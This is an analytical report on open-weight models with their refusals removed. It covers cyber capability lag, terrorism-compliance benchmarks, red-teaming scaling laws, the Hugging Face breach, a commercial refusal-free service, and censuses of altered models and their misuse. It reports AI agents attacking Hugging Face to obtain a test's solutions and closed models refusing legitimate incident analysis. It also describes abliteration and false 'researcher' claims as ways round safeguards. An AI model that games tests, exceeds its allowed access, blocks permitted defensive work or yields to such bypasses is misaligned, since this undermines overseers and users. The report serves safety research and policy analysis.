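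AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that test particular skills, where GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test on. A model may also stall on a network because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it knows enough about hacking to continue.

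The lag of DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, depended heavily on the kind of task. It was 5 months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was released 7 months earlier and had not been at the frontier.

AISI did not use special training or tools to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But the lag it measured does not predict how soon open models will catch up with the latest closed ones. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded, both in April 2026. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before those advances, and Kimi K3, which came out three months after them, still scored far below the most recent frontier models.

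Open models can be much cheaper for the same work. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs help if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it gets stuck at the same step every time.

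Estimates of the lag in general capability are less precise. According to CBS News, Tech Against Terrorism reported in October 2026 that some models with their safeguards removed were only months behind the frontier. The gpt-oss results also suggest a short lag, since the altered version, from August 2025, came close to o3, which OpenAI had released that April. But o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model in biology, because the company was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High. If The Decoder is right about Kimi K3, open models may also be closer to the frontier on ordinary tasks than in the areas where closed developers block dangerous requests. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months covers only cybersecurity, so it can't be applied to biology or chemistry.

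### Willingness to help terrorists

The gpt-oss and Kimi K3 tests mainly measured capability. Tech Against Terrorism designed its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure what models agree to provide, and piloted it on 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts. Its *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) reports that 57% of the responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so a simple search for refusal phrases would have counted these responses as safe.

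The two models whose safeguards had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Whether a model was open made little difference by itself. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, while the two models without safeguards ranked lowest, along with two from the French company Mistral.

The ordinary models' refusals depended heavily on what the user claimed to want. When the researchers said the same requests were for research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. A second edition in October 2026 covered 134 models and 627 requests. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer just under 2% of the time, while those who said they were safety researchers got one 16.9% of the time.

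On these figures, the effect of removing refusals depends on whether the user would otherwise lie about their purpose. A safety-removed model that answers everything gives more than 50 times as many usable answers as an ordinary model gives a terrorist who admits their purpose. If the terrorist instead claims to be a researcher, the increase is about sixfold at most (100% divided by 16.9%), and with the pilot's 42% it would be less than two and a half times. That is still a large difference, and the user of a safety-removed model doesn't have to invent a story. Removing refusals most helps people who would not have thought to lie, or whose requests ordinary models refuse whatever the excuse.

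All 13 safety-removed models failed the second edition. Many ordinary models also failed, partly because the standard is strict, and the overall failure rate was about three in five. According to CBS News, a model fails if it scores below 90 overall or gives even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. A model that refuses almost everything could therefore fail alongside one that refuses nothing, so the scores are more informative than the failure rate.

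A model can comply with a harmful request without giving useful help. Tech Against Terrorism claims that about a third of the pilot's responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. It ran equivalent searches automatically, gathered what a competent person might find in a similar time, and graded the difference. This is a better test than counting answers, because a model gets no credit for repeating what is easy to look up.

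But the result depends on how good the search was. If the automated search missed a page that a determined person would have found, the grader would credit the model with uplift it did not provide. An answer can also be more detailed than anything online because the model made up the details. Checking for that requires an expert and, for some subjects, a laboratory.

Other features of the pilot could make it understate the danger. The researchers asked each question once, in English, without following up, and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on their list. Real users can spend weeks asking a model to explain, correct and expand its answers. Neither edition tested whether people could carry out a task with the model's help. According to CBS News, the October report acknowledges that compliance does not prove that anyone could use the answers.

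Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, responding to that report, called the benchmark one useful signal among many and argued that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". Refusals can also block legitimate work, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate the attack on its servers. This is a fair objection to treating every model without safeguards as dangerous, but the measured compliance is still a concern because a model that no longer refuses defenders will also help attackers.

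### From a good answer to a successful result

The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised uplift study in a physical laboratory, the largest public trial so far on novices and potentially dangerous biology. The few earlier hands-on studies tended to be short or to have ten or fewer participants. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning which participants had used a model, which made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

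By then, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Those tests do not show whether novices can get expert-level help from a model, or apply its answers over a long, complicated task. The trial was designed to measure what people achieve in the laboratory.

A model that scores highly on exams may not make its user equally capable. Exam questions are well formed, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Even a correct answer does not give them practical skill. Laboratory work also takes many steps, and one mistake can spoil all the earlier work.

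The distinction between a model's scores and its user's performance also applies to OpenAI's worst-case results. The altered gpt-oss passed the expert baseline on written questions, but that does not mean a novice using it could work like an expert. Wallace and colleagues say of their cybersecurity tests that a good performance does not prove that a model is highly dangerous, but a poor one strongly suggests that it lacks important skills. The trial used models from mid-2025, about the same age as gpt-oss. Newer models are more capable, and people have had more practice using them, so results from mid-2025 models may understate the help that current ones can give.

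A good answer from a model leads much more directly to a successful result when the harm needs no laboratory. Kimi K3 carried out the steps of the simulated network attack itself, so the skill of the person directing it mattered far less. A fraudulent message or a piece of propaganda is ready to use once the model has written it.

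## Open models as generators of test attacks and harmful examples

Safety teams also need harmful text, because they test models and train filters with it. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had people try to provoke harmful answers from language models, and Perez and colleagues had one language model write the tests for another. A model can write thousands of tests in a day, while a person might write a few dozen careful ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) cites both studies as origins of the present methods.

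### The red-team loop

Automated red teaming now usually runs a generator, a target model and a judge model in a repeating loop, as Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes. Testers can turn the target's failures into bug reports, or train the target on the inputs it failed, each paired with the answer it should have given.

Suppose a company is testing a homework chatbot, and the judge marks 200 of 5,000 answers as harmful. Staff read the 200 and discard 20 that are harmless. They train the chatbot on 130 of the remaining 180 and set 50 aside. If the chatbot then handles the 130 correctly but still fails on most of the 50, it has learned particular wordings and not the general rule. The team also has to test the chatbot on ordinary homework questions, since a chatbot that refuses everything would pass every red-team test.

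The judge's errors affect the whole loop. A company whose judge checked only for refusal phrases, like the lenient judge in Nguyen and colleagues' translation experiment, would send its engineers many bug reports about harmless answers.

The number of failures can mislead even when the judge is right. Generators that learn by trial and error tend to find a narrow range of successful attacks, according to Help Net Security, so a thousand failures may come from one weakness. A team would learn more from 20 failures with different causes.

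### Why refusals get in the way

A safety-tuned model makes a poor generator because a request for a test attack looks much like a request for a real one. If a researcher asks for a threatening message to test a filter, the model may refuse or write something so mild that any filter would handle it. The filter then passes, and its low attack success rate looks like evidence of safety even though the test was too weak to show it.

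The refusals also distort the mix of tests. If a generator refuses 10% of requests for misleading advertisements and 90% of requests for violent threats, a team that asks for 1,000 of each gets 900 advertisements and 100 threats. The team has fewer tests for the more serious harm, and an average over the whole set would hide this imbalance.

Defenders also want this material for harm classifiers, models that sort text into harmful and harmless. A classifier needs many labelled examples of both kinds. Real harmful examples can be scarce, especially for a new kind of misuse, and they may contain victims' personal details. A generator that doesn't refuse can write synthetic examples instead, in whatever languages, lengths and styles the classifier will have to handle.

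Harmless examples matter as much as harmful ones, particularly when they resemble harmful requests. Suppose one in 1,000 requests to a service is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of these but also blocks 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 harmful ones and 9,990 harmless ones, so about ten in eleven blocked requests would be harmless. Better training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, would reduce the number blocked by mistake. An ordinary safety-tuned model can write most of these examples, so a defender needs the unrestricted generator for only part of the data.

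If an altered model wrote all the harmful examples and real users wrote all the harmless ones, the classifier could score very well by learning to recognise the model's style. It would then miss threats written by people. Generating both classes with the same model reduces this problem, but the team still needs some real harmful messages for the final test.

Researchers who build evaluations need harmful answers as well as harmful requests, because they can't tell whether a judge model works without testing it on answers of known severity. Using a model that never refuses also keeps refusals from confounding some experiments, such as Souly and colleagues' test of whether jailbreaks lower the quality of answers.

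Automation can also spare annotators some unpleasant work, since those who write or label abuse may spend whole days reading it. If a generator writes 20,000 examples and a judge sorts them, a team could have people check only 400, or 2%. Those people would probably get the hardest cases, though, and someone still has to read enough examples to notice when the judge is wrong.

A large developer doesn't need to download a safety-removed model for any of this, because it can switch off the safeguards on its own models. OpenAI did so in July 2026 when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model through a test of hacking ability. The two models attacked Hugging Face to find the test's solutions, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). A generator that only writes text could not have done this. A team that gives a generator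 tools and a network connection has to contain it as carefully as any other dangerous software.

University researchers, small security firms and most companies that build on AI have no such internal version. They can ask a closed developer for special access or alter an open-weight model, but altering an open-weight model limits them to the capability that open models have.

### How capability affects red teaming

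A generator's capability strongly affects the attacks it finds. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* measured this with more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, and more than 600 in a later version. The models came from different families and ranged widely in size and ability. The attackers used methods that imitate human red-teamers. Safety-tuned models often refuse this work, so the researchers removed the refusal behaviour of the open-weight models they used as attackers. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro.

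More capable models were better attackers, but success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Success also correlated with high scores on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro, which suggests that an attacker benefits from understanding people and how to persuade them. The correlation can't show that persuasion is the cause, because models that do well in social science tend to do well in other subjects too.

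The researchers then fitted a curve for each target. They converted exam scores to log-odds, a scale on which the step from 90% to 95% counts for more than the step from 50% to 55%:

$$\delta=\ln\frac{a}{1-a}-\ln\frac{t}{1-t},\qquad \text{predicted ASR}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(k\delta+b)}}$$

Here *a* is the attacker's score, *t* is the target's score, and $\delta$ is the capability gap, which is negative when the attacker is the weaker model. The number *k* sets how steeply success rises with the gap, and *b* sets how often an attacker succeeds against a target of equal capability. Both are estimated from actual attacks on that target.

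For Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the study gives a score of 0.60, with *k* = 1.54 and *b* = 1.23. An attacker that scores 0.40 has this gap:

$$\delta=\ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40}\approx-0.81$$

Then $k\delta+b\approx-0.02$, and the predicted success rate is about 50%. The same calculation for other attackers gives:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap $\delta$ | Predicted success against Llama 3.3 70B |
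|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.79 | 18% |
| 40% | −0.81 | 50% |
| 60% | 0 | 77% |
| 80% | 0.98 | 94% |

A company that tested Llama 3.3 70B with the weakest of these generators would measure an attack success rate of 18% and might think the model fairly safe. An attacker using a generator as capable as the target would succeed against it 77% of the time. A red team therefore needs a generator at least as good as the ones attackers can get, which is probably the best technical argument for letting defenders use capable models that don't refuse.

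The curve applies equally to attackers. Copies of Llama 3.3 70B that people have already downloaded stay as they are, so each better open-weight model that someone turns into a generator raises the predicted success rate of attacks against them. The same holds for any other model that stays in service without an update. Operators can put filters around such a model, but its own refusals will protect it less and less.

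Newer targets have some protection if they improve along with the attackers. In log-odds, an attacker scoring 64% is as far behind a target scoring 80% as an attacker scoring 40% is behind one scoring 60%. With the same *k* and *b*, both attackers would succeed half the time. A leading closed model would therefore become easier to attack if open models trailed it by less, even if its safety tuning were as good as before.

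Human red-teamers' abilities, by contrast, stay roughly constant while the targets improve. If an attacker's score stays at 60%, and *k* and *b* again don't change, its predicted success falls from 77% against an equal target to 43% against a target scoring 80%, and to 18% against one scoring 90%. If human testers follow this pattern, a low success rate among them will become weaker evidence of safety as models advance.

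These projections depend heavily on *k* and *b* staying the same, and they differ from one target to another. A developer can't work out how vulnerable a new model is from its exam score, because the developer has to attack the model first to fit the curve. The study also covers only attacks that resemble what a human red-teamer would do, and other methods may depend less on the attacker's capability.

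MMLU-Pro is a less reliable measure near the top of its range, because the two-point shifts that a change of wording can cause matter more there. An error of that size in the attacker's score moves the prediction by about 2 points when both models score 60%, but by about 6 when both score 90%. For the strongest models, a harder exam would measure the gap between the two models more reliably.

### The Hugging Face investigation

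Defenders also need models that will handle harmful material during a real attack. After the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Its staff had to reconstruct the order of events, find out which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse a security incident with frontier models from commercial services, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The work meant submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' guardrails blocked it. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

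The closed models' failure is hard to fix with better classifiers alone, because a stolen password list or a piece of attack code is the same text whether an investigator or a thief submits it. Training on more near misses can help a classifier distinguish a nurse's question from a poisoner's, but here the harmful and harmless requests may be identical, so the provider would have to know who is asking to tell them apart.

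Hugging Face ran its local analysis on the original release of GLM-5.2, not a version with its refusals removed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes this analysis as free of safety restrictions, but that is true only of the provider's filters, which no longer applied. The incident therefore supports keeping a capable open-weight model ready, as Hugging Face recommends, but is much weaker evidence that defenders need models with their refusals removed. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

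It is also unclear how widespread the refusals were. Hugging Face wrote of several frontier models without naming them, while Fortune (2026) mentions only one, from a leading US company. But The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reports that other security researchers had already complained that the guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 hinder defenders who ask about cybersecurity.

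The breach soon became part of a larger argument over whether to restrict open models. Axios reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering banning them. A week later the chip company Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to give defenders open frontier models they can inspect and run themselves. Its members and other companies, including OpenAI, signed an open letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely.

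Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. According to Help Net Security, he agreed that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and said that Anthropic had never proposed banning them. But he rejected the letter's claim that open access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In some areas where attackers have a strong advantage, he thought it at least as likely that open access would help them more, and he wanted rigorous testing before release to settle the question.

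The breach is a single case, so it isn't enough evidence to choose between these positions. An open model helped the defender, but the defender was a company with unusual expertise in running such models. A hospital or a small manufacturer might not have been able to do the same within hours. Amodei's argument depends on the field, since a software company can often repair a flaw within days of finding it, while many people would remain vulnerable to a new pathogen for much longer.

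Closed developers have tried to help defenders without opening their models to everyone. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, vetted programmes to which the companies restrict their most capable cybersecurity models. A vetted defender may get a better model than any open one, and the developer can still withdraw access. But vetting takes time, so a company that applies after a break-in may get access too late, and it must still send its evidence to an outside provider.

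### A commercial service without refusals

Around the beginning of September 2026, a US start-up began offering a capable Chinese open-weight model after removing its refusals. Customers use it through a web browser or connect it to their own software. The company advertises it for offensive cybersecurity, red teaming and testing AI agents. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports the company's claim that the change left the model's reasoning and coding abilities intact. Tests on smaller models make a small loss of ability plausible, but the claim comes from the company selling the model.

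The company's co-founder argues that defenders need to model bad actors to move as fast as possible. SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch article, reports that supporters say such a service lets defenders reproduce harmful behaviour before they meet it in a real attack. The capability-gap study partly supports this argument, because a team whose generator is weak or tends to refuse requests will underestimate what a strong attacker could do. The service also saves small teams the cost of the hardware a large model needs.

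Some security firms find unrestricted models useful for advanced red teaming, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models. A firm that can do its own fine-tuning gets a generator suited to its work and keeps its clients' data in-house. A service offering unrestricted models is therefore most useful to defenders who lack that skill, though it also helps wrongdoers who lack it.

Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares models without refusals to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them for harm. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, fears a grey market of companies that sell altered versions of other developers' models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that US companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. These are mainly predictions and objections of principle, and none establishes how much harm this service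 has added.

The marginal risk is smaller than the advertising might suggest, because people can already download other models with their safeguards removed. But running a large model takes expensive computers and some skill, and a hosted service removes both obstacles for the price of a subscription or a few requests. A criminal who could run only a small altered model on a laptop can now rent a much stronger one.

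According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), the company does not offer the altered weights for download, so it could apply the same controls to its customers as a closed-model developer. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, so it evidently considers some limits compatible with its business.

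The company has so far used few of these controls. SC Media reports that it is working on preventing violence but has not introduced robust identity checks. It offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own rules. This helps customers who want to limit harmful output, but those with bad intentions would leave it off. Fame Systems adds that the company doesn't store prompts or answers, which protects security firms' confidential tests but leaves investigators little evidence if someone uses the service to commit a crime.

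Identity checks would probably be a small burden for legitimate red teams. A security firm can show its registration and a contract with the client whose system it is testing, and a university can vouch for its researchers. The checks would be harder to pass for independent researchers and for defenders in countries where the company can't easily verify documents. A verified customer could still misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the checks would work better if the company also kept records for a limited period.

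A service could also restrict each account to the subjects its owner has a reason to work on. Someone training a harassment filter needs abusive messages but no working attack code. The code would be available to a team testing a company's network, which has no need for help with biology. Such limits would meet most of the needs that defenders describe, though the service would refuse some requests when a project changes direction.

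A customer refused by one company could still go to a less careful competitor or download an altered model. Customer checks would mostly stop people who lack the hardware and skill to run a large model themselves, as long as other sellers applied similar rules. Checks would not have met Hugging Face's need to keep stolen credentials on its own machines, but an unaltered open-weight model was enough for that work.

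## How altered models spread and what they have been used for

A company that runs an altered model as a hosted service can keep the weights private. Other models with their safeguards removed circulate as free files, which often pass through several people before reaching the user. Researchers have counted these files reasonably well, but they know much less about who runs them and even less about the harm that results.

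### From one altered file to many copies

An altered model begins to spread when someone removes its refusals and uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face. The file may be too large for an ordinary computer. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Quantisation, the usual form of compression, rounds the weights to coarser values. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on many laptops.

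Compressing an altered model doesn't restore its refusals. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a sample of compressed models and their uncompressed versions on 55 harmful requests. The compressed models answered without a refusal phrase 68% of the time, compared with 72% for the uncompressed versions, and judge models rated the answers about equally harmful.

The people who compress altered models are mostly different from the people who alter them. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a census by an AI security company, identifies at least 1,055 Hugging Face accounts that published altered models and at least 1,011 that published compressed copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published altered models also published compressed copies. Most of them (61%) published a single altered model, whereas three accounts produced 52% of the compressed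 copies. The largest of these three takes requests from the public and has partly automated the compression.

Many compressed copies then enter a registry, a catalogue from which a program can fetch a model and set it up automatically. Software developers build on whatever is easiest to install. Among the applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, 43% mention one popular registry in their instructions and 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face. Another 110 applications refer to Telegram, a messaging app. People can use a Telegram bot without technical skill and may not know which model is answering.

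According to 10a Labs, one company commissioned an altered model from a hobbyist for its own paid service. Volunteers then published 73 compressed copies of the model so that it would remain available if the company closed.

By this stage, deleting the first upload achieves little, because copies remain under other accounts, in other formats and on private discs, and nobody has a list of them. Smaller hosting sites also copy models from Hugging Face to attract users. Lin and colleagues searched five of those sites and found 3,826 (33%) of the models they had identified on Hugging Face.

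After 10a Labs had collected the data for its census, one of the three accounts that had published the most compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models. The account had published 936 copies, 11% of all those in the census. 10a Labs says that further copies of these models remain available elsewhere, but does not say how many, so the removal may have made some of the less popular models harder to find.

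Whether an altered model survives probably depends on its popularity. Each has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 models, or about nine each. The remaining models average fewer than two, and a model that nobody has copied is lost if its only upload is removed.

Even if a site deleted every altered copy of a model, someone could make another, because the developer's original release is still available and removing its safeguards has become quick. Reporters removed the safeguards from a Meta model in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The site would have to keep deleting new copies for as long as people wanted them.

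### Why the counts disagree

10a Labs collected 17,727 candidates from Hugging Face by searching for 55 terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and gathering everything that 15 prolific makers had published. GPT-5 sorted them and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original altered models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges (blends of several models) and 178 datasets. They date from January 2024 to early March 2026.

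GPT-5 made a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions by hand or measured its error rate. The census also counts repositories (the folders that users upload) rather than distinct models. If two people alter the same model in the same way and each upload the result, it counts two originals.

Lin and colleagues had found 11,598 "uncensored" models by July 2025, eight months before 10a Labs' count of 12,360. The two studies counted different things, so the 7% difference between their totals is not a measure of growth.

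10a Labs included only models whose safeguards someone had deliberately weakened. Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, including base models that had never been trained to refuse. Their list goes back to March 2022, when most open models that answered harmful requests did so because nobody had trained them not to. A base model can answer harmful requests as readily as an altered one, but it is evidence of what developers chose to release rather than how users altered models.

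They also searched differently, by gathering 17,104 candidate models and 1,309 datasets, linking each model to the models and data it came from, and training a neural network to spread known labels along those links. The network can therefore flag a model whose description doesn't mention safeguards if its maker trained it on a dataset of harmful answers. It matched 98.9% of the known model labels, against 74.2% for a simple keyword search. But those labels came largely from the models' own descriptions, so the 98.9% partly measures agreement with the makers' claims.

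Lin and colleagues therefore tested a sample of 84 "uncensored" models directly and confirmed the label for all of them. These models answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for safety-tuned models. A model counted as "uncensored" may thus still decline nearly a third of harmful requests, far more than the two safety-removed models in the terrorism benchmark's pilot declined.

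Most of the models in both totals are compressed copies. Lin and colleagues counted 8,647 copies, and removing them leaves 2,951 models. Without copies, the later census by 10a Labs has 4,018 models, all originals or merges, which is about a third more. That difference is more believable than the 7% gap between the full totals, but the two censuses still use different definitions.

Hugging Face lists more than 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. "Abliterated" refers to one family of methods for removing a model's refusals, so the count leaves out models altered by fine-tuning. It probably includes many compressed copies, because copies usually keep the original model's name.

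| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs, originals only | January 2024 to March 2026 | Uploads whose makers deliberately weakened the safeguards | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs, everything | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals, compressed copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Lin and colleagues | March 2022 to July 2025 | Models without proper safeguards, including base models and compressed copies | 11,598 |
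| WXXI News | 2026 | Models on Hugging Face altered by one family of methods | Over 6,000 |

The figure of 3,471 comes closest to the number of different altered models. It may be too high because of duplicates, and it leaves out models on other hosting sites and in private collections, which 10a Labs did not search.

WXXI News also cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security. NCITE found that abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber those altered by other methods. In Lin and colleagues' data from mid-2025, trained or fine-tuned models outnumbered abliterated ones by 1,620 to 548. Abliteration has probably become the more common method since then, although the two studies classified models differently.

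### Growth after automation

Until late 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of how models work internally. A free tool then automated the job. Makers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before its release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of makers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

On the available figures, the tool accounts for only part of this rise. Makers used it for 55.5% of November's originals and 54% of those in the first quarter of 2026. If its share was about 55% throughout, other methods produced about 150 models a month, well above the old average of 89. Some makers of those models may have used the tool without mentioning it, since the makers of 38% of all the originals in the census either give no method or don't name a tool.

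Production was also growing before the tool existed. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uploads in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, counting compressed copies and base models. An average over the 22 months before the release does not show any growth within them, so comparing 338 with the rate just before the release would probably show a smaller jump.

The supply of models to alter has widened too. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new uploads in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and their share has since stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to availability. Alibaba's models, which account for 80% of the Chinese-derived uploads, are popular with open-weight users generally. The most productive makers differ widely in which country's models they prefer.

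The danger from altered models does not grow in proportion to their number. About 41% of the uploads have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but far less capable than the leading open models. Once many altered versions of a small model are available, another adds almost nothing to what a wrongdoer could already download, whereas a single altered version of a much stronger model might add a lot.

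The number of new applications began to rise in mid-2025, before the removal tool came out. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. 10a Labs links the increase to the popular registry, which was becoming easier to use at the time. This is plausible, but the only evidence is that the two happened together. AI coding assistants were also improving in 2025 and made every kind of small application quicker to write.

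### What download counts cannot show

The maker of the automated removal tool told reporters that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. The Irish Times attributes both figures to him. Even if they are accurate, they may be a poor guide to how many people use these models.

Download counts don't reliably show how much a model is used, because they count requests for files. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, explains that automated software tests and bots repeatedly fetch the same model, which inflates the count, especially for small models. A hobbyist who collects 50 altered models adds 50 downloads, even if he never opens most of them. Counts can also understate use, since a company can download a model once, store it and serve it to 14,000 users.

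Lin and colleagues report a mean of 15,461 downloads per model, but this average is misleading. About 92% of their models had no more than 10,000 downloads, and the ten most popular account for nearly half of the total. Several of those ten, including the most downloaded, with almost 20 million, are ordinary developers' releases that never had proper safeguards, so their downloads don't measure demand for models with the safeguards removed.

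Download counts are more useful for comparing models. *The ATOM Report* finds that they correlate strongly with the other usage data available on open models, so a model with a hundred times more downloads than another very likely has more users. This finding covers open models in general, and altered ones could differ if their users rely more on private copies.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj finds that the top 5% of providers receive over 60% of the downloads of altered models, and the top 20 providers nearly 86%. More than half of the models he identified come in a format meant for home computers, but the most downloaded versions are uncompressed. This fits poorly with 10a Labs' view that a model becomes practically available only after someone compresses it. The uncompressed files may go mainly to people with powerful machines, or to those who plan to compress or modify them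 further, but download counts can't distinguish these groups.

### What people build with them

10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use an altered model, recommend one or select one by default. Unrestricted chatbots make up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. The company classed 411 projects (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they are designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could be used legitimately or harmfully.

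The scheme has no category for harmless applications, so a program that uses an altered model to summarise a lawyer's documents locally would count as ambiguous. The definition of "malicious" is also broad, since even a generator of crude jokes arguably exploits the lack of safeguards. At the other extreme, only nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects and found 229 that used models from the study's list. They judged 14 (6%) to be malicious, all for erotic or otherwise offensive role-play and storytelling. Most of the rest had benign purposes.

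The 25% and 6% figures differ partly because of their dates and search terms, but probably more because of their definitions. Neither figure measures harm, because a project can be on GitHub without anyone using it. GitHub users give "stars" to projects they like, and the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' census had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each.

Websites give better evidence of actual use. Lin and colleagues started with 853 sites that advertised uncensored AI and identified the models behind 65 of them. Fifty-two of those sites used at least one open-weight model without safeguards. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered erotic role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic storytelling, with some offering more than one. About 71% charged for credits or subscriptions, and 25 of the 52 were breaking a licence that forbids commercial use.

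The researchers count all erotic role-play as malicious. Many people would disagree when the characters are adults, and such role-play is lawful in many countries. The hacking services are closer to what most readers would call cybercrime, although legitimate security testers might use them too.

### Recorded misuse and the model behind it

To connect a harmful act to an altered model, an investigator has to establish which model the person used and then what its answers contributed to the act. Few published cases establish both.

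Lin and colleagues identified the models behind the 52 websites fairly reliably, using network traffic for 30 of them and settings pages or user discussions for the others. But 37 of the sites also offered safety-tuned or closed models, so knowing which models a site runs doesn't show which one wrote a particular answer.

The clearest case of serious harm involves one of the role-play sites, which had more than 14,000 active users. Journalists reported that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The site's rules forbid such prompts and it has begun to remove them, but some users disguise them. Lin and colleagues learned from user discussions that the site ran two altered models under new names that hid their origin. The site also offered closed models to customers who paid more, and the published evidence does not show which models produced the abusive conversations.

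Evidence from underground forums is weaker. Lin and colleagues searched three forums with 16,106 listings and found 32 about models on their list. Twenty promoted applications, including malicious chat services. In the other 12, experienced users taught newcomers to build their own versions instead of paying for one. A keyword search misses sellers who don't name their model, so the real number is probably higher.

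People who buy access to a harmful-content generator have only the seller's word for which model it runs on. Some sellers claimed to use an open-weight base model that was already on Hugging Face in March 2022. If this is true, the model had no safeguards to remove. But the claim could be false, since the other common way to build such a generator is to jailbreak a closed model, and a seller would have good reason to hide that.

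There is even less evidence that altered models have been used for fraud. According to WXXI News, a user on one cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated removal tool. The exchange shows that people who want to commit fraud know about altered models, but not that anyone made the calls or that a victim lost money.

The political case with the most clearly identified model and user is CopyCop, a Russian influence network. The identification comes from a single threat intelligence company, Recorded Future (2025), which found evidence that the network runs uncensored models based on Meta's Llama 3 family on its own machines. CopyCop spreads fake interviews with supposed whistleblowers and long dossiers meant to embarrass politicians in NATO countries.

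It is harder to say what the altered models added. Recorded Future describes CopyCop's methods as broadly unchanged, with marginal improvements. The main gain may be independence from Western AI companies, which could detect the network and close its accounts. That would help it survive even if its articles were no more persuasive than before.

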